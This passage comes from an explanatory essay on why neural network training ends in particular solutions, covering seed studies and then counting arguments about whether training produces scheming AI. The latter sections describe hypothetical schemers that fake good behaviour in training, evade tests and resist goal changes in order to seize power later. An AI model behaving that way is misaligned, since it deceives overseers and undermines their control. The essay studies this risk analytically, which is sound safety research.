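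It does count against the stronger claims that plain SGD samples the posterior whatever its start, and that its bias towards simple functions is strong enough to overcome any start. Sampling the posterior would have given the same accuracy from both starts, so SGD clearly had not reached equilibrium after 350 epochs. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, such as data augmentation and penalties on large weights, matters much more than researchers had thought. That holds for bad starts, but plain SGD reached 84.8% accuracy from random starts without any regularisation, which still needs an explanation.

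They also found that solutions for random labels were about as far from the random start as solutions for the correct labels, with relative distances of 0.87 and 0.95. This is evidence against the explanation that training avoids bad solutions because they lie far from random starts. Bad solutions could still occupy little of the surrounding space, because distance does not indicate volume.

### Seeds that learn different rules

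Random starts from the same prior can also lead to different behaviour. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the data and in the starting weights of a small output layer. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. Other test pairs swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66%, and the worst networks always judged that the second sentence followed from the first.

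*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found these networks form two groups, one that uses grammar and one that relies on shared words. The loss rises on the straight line between two networks from different groups. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) describes curved paths of constant training loss between the groups. Most networks along these paths relied on shared words, which suggests that gradient descent found the grammatical solutions even though the surrounding low-loss region contained many poor ones. If so, training reached grammatical solutions more often than their share of the region's volume would predict. The evidence is weak because a few constructed paths are not a random sample of the region.

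In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), whether runs split into groups depended on the size of the network and on the training data. One task was to turn statements into questions, and the training data was consistent with both a rule based on grammar and a rule based on word order. Most of the 80 six-layer networks always applied the grammatical rule, and some always applied the word-order rule. Three-layer networks formed a single group with an accuracy of around 70%.

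They saw something similar in larger language models. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, with random weights 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most runs failed to learn the answer format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all learned it. A model three times as large learned the format in every run at 10%. The distribution of training loss across runs had a single peak throughout, so it did not reveal the split.

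Tasks like these would suit a direct test of the volume hypothesis, because both outcomes occur often enough that one could compare their frequencies with the volumes of the two kinds of solution. Zhao and colleagues measured only the frequencies.

### Repeated training of language models

Complete pretraining runs, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, mostly reach similar average scores across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in the training loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at three billion weights. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports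 large differences between seeds on some benchmarks for models with 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared models trained from different seeds, which often gave different answers despite their similar scores. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four equally common answers, this means two models would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, because the models were small and often wrong.

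Networks with similar pretraining losses can generalise differently after fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small transformer with 278 seeds on statements about the relative positions of cities. The final losses were all within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on a new geometric task, accuracy on pairs of regions that never appeared together in the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. The accuracies formed a long tail rather than two clear groups, with 216 runs at the bottom and 15 at 30% or more. Only two of those 15 were among the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss.

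To find the cause, the researchers trained poor networks to match the internal activity of a good one before and during fine-tuning. This raised the accuracy of two poor networks to 27% and 28%, but training to match the good network's outputs did not help. The pretrained networks therefore differed in ways that were barely visible in their outputs on the pretraining text.

### Starting weights and data order

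In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. They made two copies of an image network, changed one slightly and trained both on exactly the same batches. Changing a single starting weight was enough to make the copies end in different valleys, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The same change had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks did not lower this barrier, so the copies were probably not just rearranged versions of each other.

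Basins of attraction must therefore be finely interleaved near a random start, at least if each basin leads to a single valley. This makes it hard to predict from the starting weights which valley a run will reach, but it does not determine how often training reaches each one. The copies also had similar test accuracy, so many of these valleys may be equally good.

Such sensitivity helps explain why changing only the starting weights and changing only the data order tend to have similar effects. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, the combined figure should be about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five runs, but the pattern is consistent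 with either change being enough to lead training to a different solution. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that the two changes had effects of similar size on unfamiliar kinds of data, and found no effect of either on ordinary test accuracy.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) concludes that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights for which kinds of text influence a language model at each stage of training. The comparison used variants of a 160-million-weight model from the PolyPythias collection, some of which were supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that these variants in fact had the same starting weights and data order as the original, so the comparison probably provides little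 evidence about the effect of starting weights. Yet by the end of training these variants were about as far from the original in weight space as models trained on the data in a different order, so a small disturbance during training had been enough to separate them.

Yang and Park tested whether good results come from the starting weights or the data order by swapping starting weights and data orders among ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. Good results came from particular combinations, so it makes little sense to call a set of starting weights good or bad without specifying the data order.

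## Counting arguments about the goals a trained AI will have

Some AI safety researchers have tried to predict the goals of advanced AI systems from the idea that training tends to find the most common kind of solution. The best-known attempt is the counting argument for scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that does well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. During training, a schemer could behave just like an AI with the goal its developers intended. It would behave differently only in situations that training does not cover, just as two networks can fit the same training images and label new ones differently.

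### The argument

Carlsmith considers a model that pursues goals, understands its own training and gets high reward, the score that training tries to raise. Suppose its developers reward it for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its actions. The argument then has four steps:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It could value gold coins in the episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
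2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Models that value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time have the same reason to collect the coins, because poor results could lead training to change their goals before they gain power.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Other things equal, one should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming works. Carlsmith doubts this for several reasons. Training might keep changing the model's goal however well the model performs, or the model's chance of gaining power might be too small to justify the effort. Most long-term goals would then give no reason to scheme, so the count of goals that lead to scheming would shrink even before considering volume.

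Carlsmith also does not accept the move from the third step to the fourth as it stands. The fourth step would follow if training were equally likely to select each individual model, but the two classes of model differ in ways that may affect which one SGD selects. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant, and Bob eats at one of them. The probability that he chose Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if each cuisine is equally likely. If Bob loves Mexican food, the number of restaurants hardly matters.

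Carlsmith does find a weaker version persuasive, the "hazy counting argument", in which scheming deserves substantial weight because training seems to have many ways to produce a schemer, unless there is a good reason to think it avoids doing so. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. After weighing it with several others, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model with somewhat more than human ability, trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks.

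### The same reasoning about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalise. More functions overfit than generalise, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, while one that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function. By the counting argument, training should therefore produce a network that overfits.

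Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of them gets even half of all problems right. The network nevertheless generalised to new problems.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes, as with restaurants and cuisines. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version of the argument, because for a long time overfitting also seemed possible in "lots of ways". They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

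The objection defeats any argument that gives every function the same probability. It removes a reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect none, so it does not by itself support a figure as low as 0.1%. Carlsmith replied that before anyone had trained a network, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. Learning that networks generalise should make scheming seem less likely only if the bias that prevents overfitting also works against schemers.

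Researchers know that training rarely produces overfitting networks because such networks fail on held-out test data. But a capable schemer would pass the same tests, so good test results are weak evidence that schemers are rare.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect a draw from it to be an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to those of creationists, who calculate that almost no sequence of amino acids makes a working protein and conclude that proteins could not have evolved. Natural selection makes that calculation irrelevant. The comparison works well against counts of all possible goals, but less well against Carlsmith's argument, which counts only models already selected for high reward. If schemers and non-schemers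 behave identically in training, further selection on that behaviour cannot separate them.

### Counting weight settings or programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended a version of the counting argument, replied in the discussion below the essay that Belrose and Pope should have counted weight settings or programs, weighted by a suitable prior. Under that count, short programs have the advantage because they leave more bits free to vary, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' illustration.

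In the addition example, a program that memorises the training set must store 992 problems and their answers, which takes about 32,000 bits. Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A long random string of bits is then about 2^31,000 times as likely to begin with the addition program as with the memorising program, since the remaining bits can be anything. The weighted count therefore predicts generalisation.

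This answers the overfitting objection but removes much of the original argument's appeal, because although it is easy to see that more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, it is far from obvious that more weight settings do. Belrose replied that an argument based on the real initialisation distribution no longer relies on indifference and should not be called a counting argument. Hubinger accepted that nobody understands the weight space of real networks well enough to do the count there, and so reasons from simpler priors over programs or circuits.

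### How much the number of goals can add

In comments written after GPT-5 was released in 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A specification that ends with "the goal is" and leaves the rest to chance is shorter than one that ends with "the goal is helpfulness". Many different schemers fit the shorter specification because it leaves the goal open.

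Suppose a prior assigns probability 2^−k to a goal that takes k bits to specify. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. If all are equally complex, each takes 50 bits. If one of them produces a non-schemer and the rest produce schemers, the odds in favour of scheming are about 2^50, or 10^15, to 1.

But schemers also need to work out why they should do well in training and to keep checking whether they can safely seize power. If this takes c extra bits, the odds fall to

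2^(50 − c) to 1,

and they favour non-schemers once c exceeds 50. Adding more possible goals cannot raise the total probability of all goals above 1. The advantage from counting is therefore at most 2^k, where k is the number of bits needed to specify the simplest goal that gives a non-schemer. Carlsmith notes that a goal may be easier to specify if it matters a lot during training. At k = 10, the advantage would be at most about 1,000.

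Carlsmith uses the same 50 bits to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal saves a network with a trillion weights at most a twenty-billionth of its capacity, which probably doesn't make up for the extra reasoning. The disagreement depends largely on the volume hypothesis. If training samples the posterior, as that hypothesis claims, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other uses, 50 bits are negligible.

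The calculation also assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope reject this assumption. They point out that networks trained as a whole usually perform better than those assembled from reusable modules, and they regard a "goal" as only a convenient description of behaviour. If they are right, the network may have no part where random content would produce a coherent long-term goal. Carlsmith replied that people do seem to represent goals explicitly, for example when they book a flight because they want to visit a city. An AI that plans in a similar way might also do so.

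One participant in the later discussion cited an experiment on goals by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. Many strange goals would also have fitted the altered episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes thought such results were weak evidence about scheming, because these agents do not understand their own training. If a model does understand its training, almost any goal fits the training data, including data meant to rule that goal out.

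### What researchers would need to measure

The argument depends on the ratio between the volume of weight settings that produce scheming models and the volume that produce non-scheming ones, counting only settings that do well in training. No published study appears to have estimated this ratio for a realistic model, and even defining it is hard.

Training with rewards usually starts from a pretrained language model, so the right prior is probably the distribution of pretrained networks rather than the initialisation prior. That distribution may already favour some goals over others. Language models also do not fit their training text perfectly, so a posterior that weights solutions by their loss would have to replace P_B(f|S), which is defined for interpolating networks.

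The function-counting experiments treated two networks as the same if they agreed on a small test set. A schemer and a non-schemer could agree on every ordinary test, so to tell them apart, the set would have to include situations in which a schemer would try to seize power. A capable schemer might recognise these as tests and behave well in them too.

Researchers can measure local volume in a small language model, but only around one solution at a time, and the counting argument depends on the total volume across all solutions. They could deliberately train a schemer and compare its local volume with that of an ordinary model. But a smaller volume would be hard to interpret, because training a network to meet any extra requirement tends to shrink its local volume. Fan and colleagues found this even for networks that generalised better.

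Known biases of neural networks give only indirect evidence about which goals a trained AI will have. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. This is reasonable, but a schemer that waits for a rare opportunity would behave normally on almost all inputs, so its average sensitivity could still be low. For example, in the seven-input perceptron, functions that output 0 on all inputs but one are on average only seven times less likely than the constant function 0. But the perceptron can place that exception at just seven of the 128 inputs, and recognising a real opportunity to seize power would require much more complex processing. The general preference for simple functions is also inconclusive, because a goal that is short to state in words need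 not be simple for a network.

### If training does not follow volume

Even a reliable volume ratio would not settle how often training produces schemers, because by Scherlis and Belrose's equation the odds also depend on how densely training concentrates its final weights in each kind of region. In a network with a trillion weights, concentrating them about 3.5 × 10^−9 percent more tightly per direction around non-schemers would cancel a 2^50 volume advantage for schemers. Concentrating them more tightly around schemers instead, by the same amount, would raise that advantage to 2^100. In image experiments, gradient descent has sometimes found better solutions than random sampling and sometimes worse ones, so there is no general rule for which way the correction goes.

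Small differences in performance could matter just as much. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal and points out that 100 training steps could overcome this ratio if each halved the space of remaining goals. Large models may train for more than a million steps. But a step can favour non-schemers only if schemers do worse in training or SGD has some other bias against them. In a posterior that weights solutions by exp(−total loss), odds of 2^100 to 1 in favour of schemers would disappear if their average loss over a billion training examples were 7 × 10^−8 higher than that of non-schemers. If it were lower by the same amount, the odds would rise to about 2^200 to 1.

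Carlsmith also gives two arguments for scheming that do not require training to sample the posterior. In one, the model acquires a long-term goal early in training, by chance, because pursuing it also earns reward. Once the model understands its training, this goal leads it to scheme, which protects the goal from further change. In the other, the model understands its training before its goal earns the maximum reward. SGD then makes the easiest change that raises the reward, and because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them is likely to be close to the model's current goal. Both arguments still involve a kind of counting, but the relevant quantity is closer to the volume of a basin of attraction than to the volume of a low-loss region.

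Differences between seeds cannot show which account is right. Carlsmith observes that fine-tuned copies of BERT that learn different rules are compatible with posterior sampling, since repeated draws from a posterior also vary. He guesses that the path of training matters and that this makes scheming more likely. A direct comparison of finished models seems to him to favour non-schemers, because schemers have to do extra reasoning, so the most likely route to a schemer is that training finds a schemer's goal early and gets stuck there. On this view, evidence that training samples the posterior would be mildly reassuring, even though the strict counting argument depends on training doing so.
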